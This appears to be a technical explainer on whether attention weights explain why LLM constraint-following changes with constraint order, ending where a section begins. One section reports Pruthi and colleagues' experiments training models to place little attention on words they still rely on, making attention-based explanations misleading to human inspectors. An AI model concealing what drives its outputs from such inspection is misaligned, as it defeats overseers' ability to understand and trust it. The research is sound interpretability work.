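# Attention patterns and constraint order: what attention analyses can and cannot say about why instruction-following varies with prompt layout

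## What an attention pattern records

A prompt to a large language model often contains several requirements, and how many of them the model satisfies can depend on their order, even when their wording stays the same. Researchers often look for the cause in attention, the mechanism that carries information from one place in a text to another, because it produces weights that anyone with access to the model's internals can record and plot.

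Suppose a shop owner writes the prompt "Describe a bicycle for a shop's website" and adds three constraints, meaning requirements that a reader or a short program can check: (A) write in French, (B) use no commas, and (C) end with the phrase "Bonne route". The same descriptions satisfy the prompt whether the constraints appear in the order A-B-C or C-B-A, yet a model may meet all three in one order and break one in the other. Something in the model's computation must differ between the two orders, and identifying it requires knowing roughly how the model turns a prompt into an answer.

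### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* puts a normal vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while "antidisestablishmentarianism" is split into five. Constraint B is therefore a short run of tokens, each at its own numbered position in the prompt.

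The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, this vector has 768 entries. It passes through a stack of layers (12 in that model), and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream: at any depth it is simply the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as

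$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}}),$$

leaving out a rescaling step that matters mostly for training. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, and appends it to the text.

Only attention can move information between positions. The feed-forward part takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back at the same position. It transforms whatever attention has already brought there. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard model of this kind, as Elhage and colleagues note, but an attention plot does not show what they do.

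### How a head computes its weights

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their separate outputs to the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. Singh (2026) points out in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that a model with 70 billion parameters has thousands.

From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors using three learned matrices. The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* together determine how much position *i* draws from position *j*. The value at position *j* is the content that travels. In the notation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced this architecture, the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Written out for a single pair of positions, the attention weight is

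$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the number of entries in a key. The output of the head at position *i* is then

$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

that is, a weighted sum of the values, passed through an output matrix that writes the result into the residual stream. The square root keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance *d*, and large products would push the softmax to a point where training hardly moves it.

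Suppose the tokens are "French", "no" and "commas", and a head is computing attention weights at the position of "commas". If *d* is 4 and the products of the head's query with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0, dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67 on "French", 0.24 on "no" and 0.09 on "commas" itself.

The weights always sum to 1, so the weight on one token also depends on the scores of the others. Adding a fourth token ahead of the others, also with a score of 2, raises the sum of the exponentials to 18.50. The weight on "French" falls from 0.67 to 0.40, although its key, the query and the match between them are unchanged. A lower weight on a constraint can therefore result from a weaker match or just from a larger contribution by other tokens to the sum.

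### What reordering changes

The sums above run only over positions up to *i* because of the causal mask, which lets a token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. In practice, the model computes all the scores and then replaces those for later positions with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. In the small example, "commas" would drop out of the sum at the position of "no". If the two remaining scores there were 2 and 1, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

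Applied to the bicycle prompt, the mask gives each constraint a different set of sources in the two versions:

| Tokens of | Can draw on, in A-B-C | Can draw on, in C-B-A |
|---|---|---|
| A (French) | the task | the task, C, B |
| B (no commas) | the task, A | the task, C |
| C (closing phrase) | the task, A, B | the task |
| the answer | everything | everything |

In A-B-C, the vectors at C's tokens can hold information about A, for instance that the closing phrase belongs to a French text. In C-B-A they cannot, in any head of any layer and however capable the model is, because information cannot pass from later tokens to earlier ones. Instead, A's tokens can take in information from C. The answer comes last in both prompts and can draw on every constraint, but it does so through the vectors at the constraints' tokens. From the second layer onwards, these vectors generally differ between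 the two prompts even where the words are identical. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) makes the same structural point about multiple-choice questions, where the internal vectors of options placed before a passage do not depend on the passage.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried to get around this asymmetry by sending the whole prompt twice, so that every token in the second copy could draw on every token in the first. They tested seven models from early 2025 or before on seven benchmarks, some of them in more than one layout, and told the models not to reason step by step. Repetition gave a statistically significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. The largest effects came on artificial tasks. When asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% correct to 97%. Padding the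 prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so length alone does not explain the gains. Gains on multiple-choice questions were larger when the options came before the question, as one would expect from the mask.

This is decent evidence that the mask hurts performance, but it doesn't isolate the mask's effect, because a second copy also gives the model two places to find each piece of information when it answers. The benchmarks also measured whether answers were correct, not whether they followed constraints. When the models reasoned step by step, the benefit mostly vanished (5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties). Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because reasoning often begins by restating the prompt, and the restatement can draw on the whole prompt.

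Reordering also changes distances. In A-B-C, the closing-phrase constraint comes right before the answer and the French constraint is furthest from it; C-B-A reverses this. Distance matters because the model has built-in information about position. Apart from the mask, the attention formula does not depend on token order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector to mark its position. Most current models use rotary position encoding instead. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes how this method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are.

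Suppose a query and a key each consist of a single pair of numbers, start out pointing in the same direction, and are rotated by one degree per position. Their dot product is largest at distance zero and falls to half that value at a distance of 60 tokens, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Real heads combine many pairs that rotate at different rates, so the product does not generally decline this simply. Still, moving a constraint can change its weight even if its content stays the same. Such differences are a form of position bias. A related effect is the attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives heavy weight whatever its content.

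Most of this description would fit GPT-2 as well as a model released this year. Sebastian Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, remarks on how similar the designs remain. But some models restrict most of their layers to nearby text. In a base model from the Marin project, dated November 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, only every fourth layer attends to the full context, and the others attend only to the last 2,048 tokens. The bicycle prompt fits inside such a window, but a constraint at the top of a long document would fall outside it. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes the spread of hybrid models, including Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano, which use full attention in only some of their layers. The other layers in these hybrids may have no attention pattern of the usual kind to inspect.

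### Processing the prompt and generating the answer

A model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, layer by layer, in a stage called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, every head computes a query, key and value, and compares the query with the keys already in memory. The model doesn't need to recompute the prompt's vectors, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing them.

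Any information from constraint A reaches the tokens of constraint C before the model generates the first word of the answer. An order effect could arise at that stage, through the information that passes between constraints, or during generation, through the information that passes from the constraints to the answer. Attention weights exist for both stages, but an analysis that records only the weights from the answer to the prompt will miss any difference in how information passed between constraints.

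### Reading a heat map

Researchers usually display attention as a heat map, a grid for one head in one layer. Each row stands for a position that draws information, each column stands for a position it may draw from, and darker cells mark larger weights. The weights in each row sum to 1, and the cells for later tokens are empty. A dark cell in the row of an answer token and the column of "French" means that, for the answer token, this head took a large share of its weighted sum from the position of "French". Researchers have long disputed whether such a grid can explain a model's behaviour.

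The grid does not show how much each token contributes to the head's output, which depends on the token's value as well as its weight. Suppose the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as before, and the values are single numbers, 0.1 at "French", 3 at "no" and 1 at "commas". The contributions are then about 0.07, 0.73 and 0.09, so "French" has by far the largest weight but contributes least. This happens in real models. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that put their weight on a default token, where the value is small, when nothing in the text matches the query.

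The vectors at a position can also hold information beyond the word there. In the A-B-C version, the vectors at "Bonne route" may already contain the information that the answer must be in French. An answer token could get this information from C while giving no weight to A, and a heat map would then make it look as if the model had ignored the demand for French.

The product of a head's query and key matrices determines where it draws information from, and the product of its value and output matrices determines what it carries. These are mathematically separate, but training may couple them to some extent. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) reports preliminary signs of this coupling in an 18-layer model, so a head's attention pattern might offer some hint of what it carries. The same experiments suggested that single functions are often spread over several heads, which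 makes any one head's pattern a partial record even of where information came from.

The grid also doesn't show what the model did with the information once it arrived. Nanda's glossary describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and make that token more likely to come next. It also describes anti-induction heads, which have the same attention pattern but make that token less likely. For constraint B, heavy weight on "no commas" could feed a computation that suppresses commas, or one that merely makes the word "commas" more likely to appear in the description. The outcome depends on the output matrix and on every later layer, including the feed-forward parts.

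## Deciding what would count as an explanation

If a researcher finds that the French constraint in the bicycle prompt receives half as much attention mass (the sum of the attention weights over its tokens) in the order C-B-A as in A-B-C, and that the model also obeys it less often, they might infer that the model broke the constraint because it attended to it less. In 2019 and 2020, researchers debated whether attention supports inferences of this kind. Most of their experiments used small recurrent networks that sort text into a few classes, which is very different from a chatbot following instructions. Their objections still help in deciding what evidence to ask for before measuring anything.

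Much of the argument depends on the difference between a plausible explanation, which convinces the person who reads it, and a faithful one, which matches what the model computes. A heat map with a dark cell at "French" is plausible because a person would look there too, but we can't tell from that whether it is faithful.

### The case against attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as judging film reviews and recognising diabetes from hospital records. Their main model, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text in both directions, updating a vector at each word. The attention layer assigns a weight to each word's vector, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights faithfully explain the prediction, they should agree with other estimates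 of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

The first test compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention and one by gradient, which estimates how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The average τ was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews, 0.2 on questions about news articles, and only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of a task that separates baseball posts from hockey posts. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them gave similarly weak agreement with attention. The gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed with each other better than either agreed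 with attention.

Agreement was much better, with average τ between 0.48 and 0.84, in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the weaker agreement. When its attention layer computes a weight for "waste", the vector at that position may already hold information from the whole review, so the weight applies to the position and not just to the word.

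For the second test, they replaced only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". An alternative set emphasised "was" and gave essentially the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights moved the prediction by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the datasets, they could often find weights almost as different from the originals as their measure allowed that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words probably determine the prediction in those cases, and moving weight away from them changed it.

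Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard, asking only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer by importance to the prediction, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In recurrent models that attend over sentences, erasing the top-weighted sentence usually had more effect than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the class.

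They then erased items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. Ranking by gradient often required fewer erasures than ranking by attention. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, cases where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered the opposite cases by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion.

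Erasure has so little effect partly because of the task. A hostile review may contain five hostile sentences, any one of which is enough for the classifier. Constraints are usually less redundant. The request for French appears only once in the bicycle prompt, although "Bonne route" gives a hint, so removing access to that request should matter more than removing one sentence of a review.

### What the reply refuted

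Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the replaced attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Choosing new weights separately for each text does not show that any trained model would produce them. A second explanation also does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent classifiers, using six of Jain and Wallace's datasets.

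In their first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones. On two news-topic tasks, this lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by less than 0.01. They dropped those tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

The second test retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies between training runs. It varied little on film-review sentences but a lot on the records of patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive.

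In the third test, a simple model that sees each word in isolation had to use weights supplied from outside. The fourth trained a complete second network, an adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The adversary's weights then also went into the simple model. The F1 scores were as follows:

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
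|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, the recurrent model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

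The simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, and it did badly with the adversary's weights on three of the four tasks. This refutes the view that trained weights are arbitrary, but it does not show that the recurrent model relied on the words it weighted heavily. Weights that help a different model must favor words that are informative about the label, but a network can give an informative word a high weight and still reach its answer some other way.

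Much of Jain and Wallace's original case still holds. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing. Their own adversarial model also achieved F1 scores on a par with the original model's on all four tasks, with substantially different attention. However, its attention could vary less than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should hesitate to rely on it.

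Their second test applies most directly to constraint order. Attention will differ somewhat between any two prompts, so a difference between layouts means little until a researcher knows how much attention normally varies.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little weight on words that they needed. If *m* is the attention mass on the forbidden words, training minimised

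$$\text{task loss} - \lambda \log(1 - m)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is close to zero when *m* is, reaches 0.69λ when the forbidden words hold half the attention, and 4.6λ when they hold 99% of it.

One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. For BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, average attention mass on gender words fell from 13.9% to below 0.001%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. A model trained without the gender words reached only 95.0%. The gap was larger on a task where pronouns alone determined the label. Accuracy there was 99.9% with almost no attention on the pronouns, compared with 72.8% without them.

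The smaller models did this in at least two ways. In a recurrent model, neighbouring positions carried the information. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the model still classified over 99% of the texts correctly. The same change reduced accuracy to about 50% in a model with no connections between words before the attention layer. Training had enlarged that model's vectors for the forbidden words, so even a tiny attention weight carried enough of them. Both mechanisms are possible with the bicycle prompt, as the previous section showed.

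Three graduate students then judged predictions from the recurrent models with the attention highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and none when they saw manipulated attention, although both models used gender. The manipulated highlights were therefore seriously unfaithful, but the students still found them fairly plausible, rating them 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the originals.

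The experiment shows that a model can make full use of a constraint while placing little attention mass on it. It doesn't show that attention in a normal model is misleading, because ordinary training has no such penalty. Reducing the attention mass also hurt performance on some tasks. In English-to-German translation, cutting the mass on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 24.4 to 20.6.

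### Different weights, same output

Even without special training, an attention head's output may not determine its weights. Take three tokens whose values are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give a weighted sum of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The rest of the network receives the same number either way, but a heat map of the first set would show the middle token as the least important, while a heat map of the second would show it as by far the most important.

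Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this generally happens once a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so 66 tokens are enough. The bicycle prompt has fewer, but the prompt and answer together would soon pass that length.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out a gap in the proof. The head's queries and keys must also be able to produce the alternative weights, and short keys limit what a head can produce across a whole text. They sampled film reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long and constructed 1,000 alternatives for each, but the head could have produced none of them. They concluded that alternatives can still exist but are harder to find than the original proof implied.

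Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the attention weights that cancels out in the weighted sum. The remainder, which they call effective attention, can include negative numbers, so it is no longer a set of shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant that restores the shares. In BERT, the subtraction removed a prominent peak of attention on a separator token in the middle layers. That peak had made no difference to the output. A difference in weights between two prompt layouts could likewise have no effect on anything downstream.

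### Why not use importance scores instead?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the dispute had overlooked a simpler option, which was to use importance scores. Most people who cite attention as an explanation want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and they are usually developers who need a faithful answer. Importance scores are designed to measure how much each input word mattered. They typically cover the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step, at which the vectors may already mix information from several words. They also take little compute, often just one forward and one backward pass through the model. Researchers had already been judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, so Bastings and Filippova asked why they didn't use the gradients directly.

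This is persuasive for the question they had in mind. If someone wants to know how much the French constraint influenced a particular answer, an importance score is the better place to start. But importance scores aren't fully reliable. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts a test in which most of the gradient-based methods for images gave similar-looking results whether the network had learned real labels or random ones. Chaszczewicz also cites later work that found little correlation among a range of importance methods. Poor agreement with one of these methods is therefore weaker evidence against attention than it first appears.

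Constraint order may also change the route by which a constraint affects the answer, which a score for each input word cannot show. Suppose the French constraint has the same importance score in both orders. Answer tokens might still draw on it directly in C-B-A but through "Bonne route" in A-B-C, and the attention weights in particular layers and heads could show this difference. Position also acts partly through these weights. Because the weights are a step in the computation, a researcher can change them and observe the result. Bastings and Filippova themselves regard the role of attention as a legitimate subject of research, separate from ranking input words.

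### What carries over to large decoder models

The specific correlations and error rates from 2019 do not carry over to most chatbots. They come from classifiers with one attention layer or from BERT, in which every token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Chatbots are usually decoders, which have a causal mask that prevents tokens from drawing on later ones.

In a standard decoder, a constraint can reach the answer only through attention, so some of the weights must matter, though any particular one may not. This largely removes the objection that attention may have little effect on the output. That objection came from older text classifiers, in several of which attention was close to optional. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that uniform weights made no substantial difference to performance in text classification, and gives this as a reason to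 doubt that the results extend to other tasks.

Mixing gets worse with depth, because positions exchange information across a decoder's dozens of layers. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT still came from the token at its own position. The median was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the original in 30% of cases. The original word could still be recovered from the final vector 93% of the time, so it is reasonable to label a column "French", but the column also contains a good deal of information from other tokens.

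A decoder also gives an analyst far more attention weights to choose from. The recurrent classifiers produced one set of weights per text, while a large decoder produces a new set in each of thousands of heads for every token of the answer. If a researcher tests 1,000 heads for a link with compliance at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by chance. Anyone who picks out a striking head after seeing the results needs to test it again on new prompts.

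The outcome is different too. Serrano and Smith warned that their test would be too coarse for language modelling, where almost any disturbance might change the most likely next word. Checkable constraints reduce this problem, because a program can check whether the finished answer complies. But a single comma anywhere in the description breaks constraint B, so the relevant moment may be one token among hundreds, which an average over the whole answer could hide.

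Work on larger models has not settled the dispute. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls earlier attempts to settle it inconclusive, and another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still warns that attention scores may not identify the explanation.

### Four claims about constraint order

"Attention explains the order effect" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. It helps to separate four claims:

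| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The weights differ between layouts | A consistent difference, larger than harmless changes to the prompt produce |
| The weights predict compliance | Better predictions on new prompts than the constraint's type and position give alone |
| Changing the weights changes compliance | A deliberate shift in the weights that alters compliance, when a similar shift elsewhere does not |
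| The weights account for the layout effect | The gap between layouts shrinks when one layout receives the other's weights |

The first claim is almost certainly true but not very informative, because reordering changes some attention weights even if compliance stays the same. The size of the difference is informative only when compared with a baseline, such as the change from rewording the task sentence.

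Prediction is a stricter test, but attention can predict compliance without causing it, because position can affect both. Suppose models attend more to whichever constraint comes last and also obey that constraint more often, for two unrelated reasons. Attention would then predict compliance across the whole dataset but not among constraints in the same position, so a researcher should test the prediction within each position.

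Testing the third claim requires an intervention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which studies GPT-2 and other decoders of up to about 3 billion parameters, does this in a sensible order. It first verifies that the intervention has redistributed attention mass, by 16% to 24%, and then tests whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. In such experiments, a researcher can overwrite the attention weights in one layer and leave everything before it untouched, and the changes after it are the effect under study. The philosophical objection that Bastings and Filippova relay, that nobody can change attention in a deep network while holding everything else constant, therefore seems too strong. Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that the model might never produce the new weights is harder to dismiss. An intervention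 is therefore more convincing if it keeps weights within the range seen in ordinary prompts than if it pushes one to its limit.

An intervention on attention can improve compliance without explaining the effect of order. Suppose a model satisfies 90% of constraints in the order A-B-C and 70% in C-B-A, and extra attention to the constraints raises these figures to 95% and 75%. Compliance has improved in both orders, but the gap is still 20 points. Suppose instead that giving each constraint in C-B-A the attention weights it receives in A-B-C raises compliance from 70% to 85%. The weights would then account for 15 of the 20 points, and the case would be stronger if the reverse swap lowered compliance in A-B-C by a similar amount. The remaining 5 points might come from the vectors that the weights multiply, which also differ between the orders.

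Only evidence for the fourth claim would show that attention faithfully explains the order effect. Getting that evidence also requires a reliable measurement of the gap in compliance. If compliance varies by 10 points between repeated runs of the same prompt, researchers cannot tell from an experiment with a few dozen prompts whether a swap has closed 15 points of a 20-point gap or only 5.

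## Measuring whether constraint order changes compliance

Before explaining an order effect, researchers need to know how large it is, which constraints it affects, and whether it exceeds the ordinary variation between equivalent prompts. To test for order effects, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, took 200 tasks from public collections of instructions, gave each task ten sets of seven constraints, and arranged every set in 12 orders, producing 24,000 prompts. The constraints came from 25 types, such as a required language, a word limit or a ban on commas, and a program checked each response against them.

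The six models were Llama-3 8B and 70B, Llama-2 13B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. In one setting, the model received the task and all seven constraints in a single turn. In the other, the user gave the task first, then added the constraints over several turns, and the researchers scored only the final response.

### The order index

Seven constraints can appear in 5,040 orders, so Zeng and colleagues needed a way to group them. They ranked constraint types by difficulty, treating a type as harder the less often models satisfied it in their data. They then compared each order with the one that runs from hardest to easiest:

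$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A pair of constraints is concordant if the harder one comes first and discordant if the easier one does. Scoring an order by its concordant and discordant pairs is the same calculation as Kendall's τ, which Jain and Wallace used to compare rankings of words.

In the bicycle prompt, suppose that writing in French (A) is the hardest constraint, avoiding commas (B) comes next, and the closing phrase (C) is the easiest. Zeng and colleagues' ranking puts the corresponding groups in that order. The index for three possible orders is then:

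| Order | Harder constraint first | Easier constraint first | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | A and B, A and C, B and C | none | (3 − 0)/3 = 1 |
| B-A-C | A and C, B and C | A and B | (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 |
| C-B-A | none | A and B, A and C, B and C | (0 − 3)/3 = −1 |

The order A-C-B also scores 0.33, although it puts the comma rule last and B-A-C puts it first. The index describes the order as a whole and doesn't show where any one constraint appears. With seven constraints, 573 orders share the value −0.05.

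Zeng and colleagues tested whether compliance varies between orders with the same index by running Llama-3-8B three times on different orders with an index of −0.05. Compliance was 56.0%, 55.5% and 56.9%. They reported a p-value of 0.998 and concluded that the variation was negligible. However, a high p-value only means that the test did not detect a difference, and results on individual prompts can change a lot even when the average over 2,000 prompts is stable. The range of about 1.4 points is still a useful baseline for how much average compliance varies when the index stays the same.

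### Results by constraint type

Moving from easy-first to hard-first orders had a much larger effect. These are the percentages for Llama-3-8B at the two extremes of the index, with the constraint groups in Zeng and colleagues' order of difficulty:

| Constraint group | One turn, easy first | One turn, hard first | Several turns, easy first | Several turns, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5 | 30.0 | 62.6 | 44.1 |
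| Language | 28.2 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| Punctuation | 23.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 69.6 |
| Format | 71.1 | 78.0 | 21.6 | 81.4 |
| Keywords | 68.6 | 77.2 | 57.8 | 85.1 |
| Upper or lower case | 49.6 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Start or end | 62.9 | 57.4 | 10.8 | 72.6 |
| Content | 81.2 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 87.2 |
| **All constraints** | 53.3 | 61.0 | 44.5 | 70.7 |
| **All seven satisfied** | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

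"Content" has a narrow meaning here: these constraints ask for a postscript or for bracketed placeholders such as [address].

Overall compliance rose by almost 8 points in single-turn tests and by 26 points in multi-turn tests. It generally rose for other models too. Qwen2.5 7B gained about 5 points in single-turn tests, and Llama-3 70B complied clearly better with hard-first orders once there were nine constraints. In multi-turn tests, every model gained roughly 10 points or more.

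Reordering the constraints did little to produce fully compliant responses. Llama-3-8B satisfied all seven constraints at most 6% of the time at any value of the index. If each constraint had an independent 61% chance of success, all seven would succeed 3.1% of the time, which is close to the 3.5% observed. A study of attention would therefore have very few complete successes to compare with failures, and would do better to examine constraints one at a time.

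### Is "hard first" really about difficulty?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that models do better when the hard constraints come first. Their results by constraint type also fit another explanation, which they do not propose. The benefit may come from an early position in one setting and from a late position in the other.

In single-turn prompts, hard-first orders move language constraints towards the front, and compliance with them rises from 28% to 67%. Content constraints move towards the back, and compliance with them falls from 81% to 75%. Constraints on the start or end of the response also move back, and compliance with them falls by about 5 percentage points. An advantage for early positions would produce this pattern regardless of how hard the constraints are. Hard-first orders would then raise average compliance because the hard constraints have more room to improve.

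Language and punctuation constraints account for most of the gain. The rounding of the published percentages implies 14,000 checks for each order, including 1,000 on language and 1,000 on punctuation. Between the two extreme orders, the number of satisfied constraints rose by about 1,070. Language and punctuation contributed about 690 of these, or 64% of the net gain, from one seventh of the checks. Compliance with length constraints, supposedly the most difficult, barely changed.

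Constraints on upper and lower case fit this reading less well, because they come near the end in hard-first orders and yet gained almost 10 points. The difficulty ranking may be part of the problem. Format is ranked harder than case, but in a single turn Llama-3-8B satisfied format constraints 71% to 79% of the time and case constraints only 49% to 59%. The "hard to easy" order therefore did not run strictly from hard to easy for this model.

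When constraints are given over several turns, a late position seems to improve compliance. Compliance rises from 17% to 87% for content constraints and from 11% to 73% for start-or-end constraints when they move to the end. It falls from 63% to 44% for length constraints when they move to the beginning. The model may write a new draft after each request and lose something that an earlier draft got right, which would explain the pattern.

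But a late-position advantage doesn't explain everything either. Compliance with language and punctuation constraints improved despite their moving earlier. Format constraints are near the middle of the ranking, so their usual position should not change much, yet compliance with them rose from 22% to 81%. The type of request that comes last may also matter. A late request for French or for fewer words can force the model to rewrite the whole response, and headings or a postscript may disappear in the process. If the last request is for a postscript, the model can just add a line. Scoring the intermediate responses would test this by showing whether the model had met a constraint and then stopped meeting it.

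*MMMT-IF* (2024), a benchmark of conversations that include images, offers some support for the late-position reading. Repeating all the earlier instructions at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. But repetition can help by itself, as it did in Leviathan and colleagues' tests, so position may not explain the whole gain.

If this reading is right, the two settings need separate explanations. Pooling them under "hard first" in an attention analysis would mean looking for one cause of what may be two or three different effects.

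### Tests in which the task has an order of its own

Some experiments that appear to study instruction order also change the task. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) gave six open models lists of 10 to 300 trivia questions, each followed by an instruction specifying which question to answer next. In linear prompts, the model had to answer the questions in the order listed, while jumping prompts used the same questions but sent it back and forth through the list.

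The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, got 85% of the questions right when it received them one at a time, 55% in linear prompts and 14% in jumping prompts. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B, the figures were 75%, 40% and 2%. Depending on the model, 33% to 60% of wrong answers came from answering the wrong question. One skipped question can misalign every answer after it, so these figures may exaggerate how often a model loses its place.

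The experiment shows that models have trouble following an explicit route through a prompt. It is much weaker evidence about constraint order, because the model doesn't have to carry out the bicycle prompt's constraints in sequence. A follow-up, *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026), suggests that keeping to a route is a separate problem from finishing it. More structured prompts raised the share of steps that models attempted from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%.

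SIFo, a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, also tests instructions that a model must follow in sequence. According to Jaffe and colleagues, accuracy declines on later steps even when the model has followed the earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues describe SIFo as the closest predecessor to their work, but object that its difficulty ranking was set by hand, based on how much text each instruction affects. A later step may also depend on more earlier steps, so its position in the prompt is hard to separate from its place in the task.

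### Position in longer lists

Other researchers have shuffled lists of parallel constraints and compared compliance across positions. This avoids the difficulty ranking, but the results disagree.

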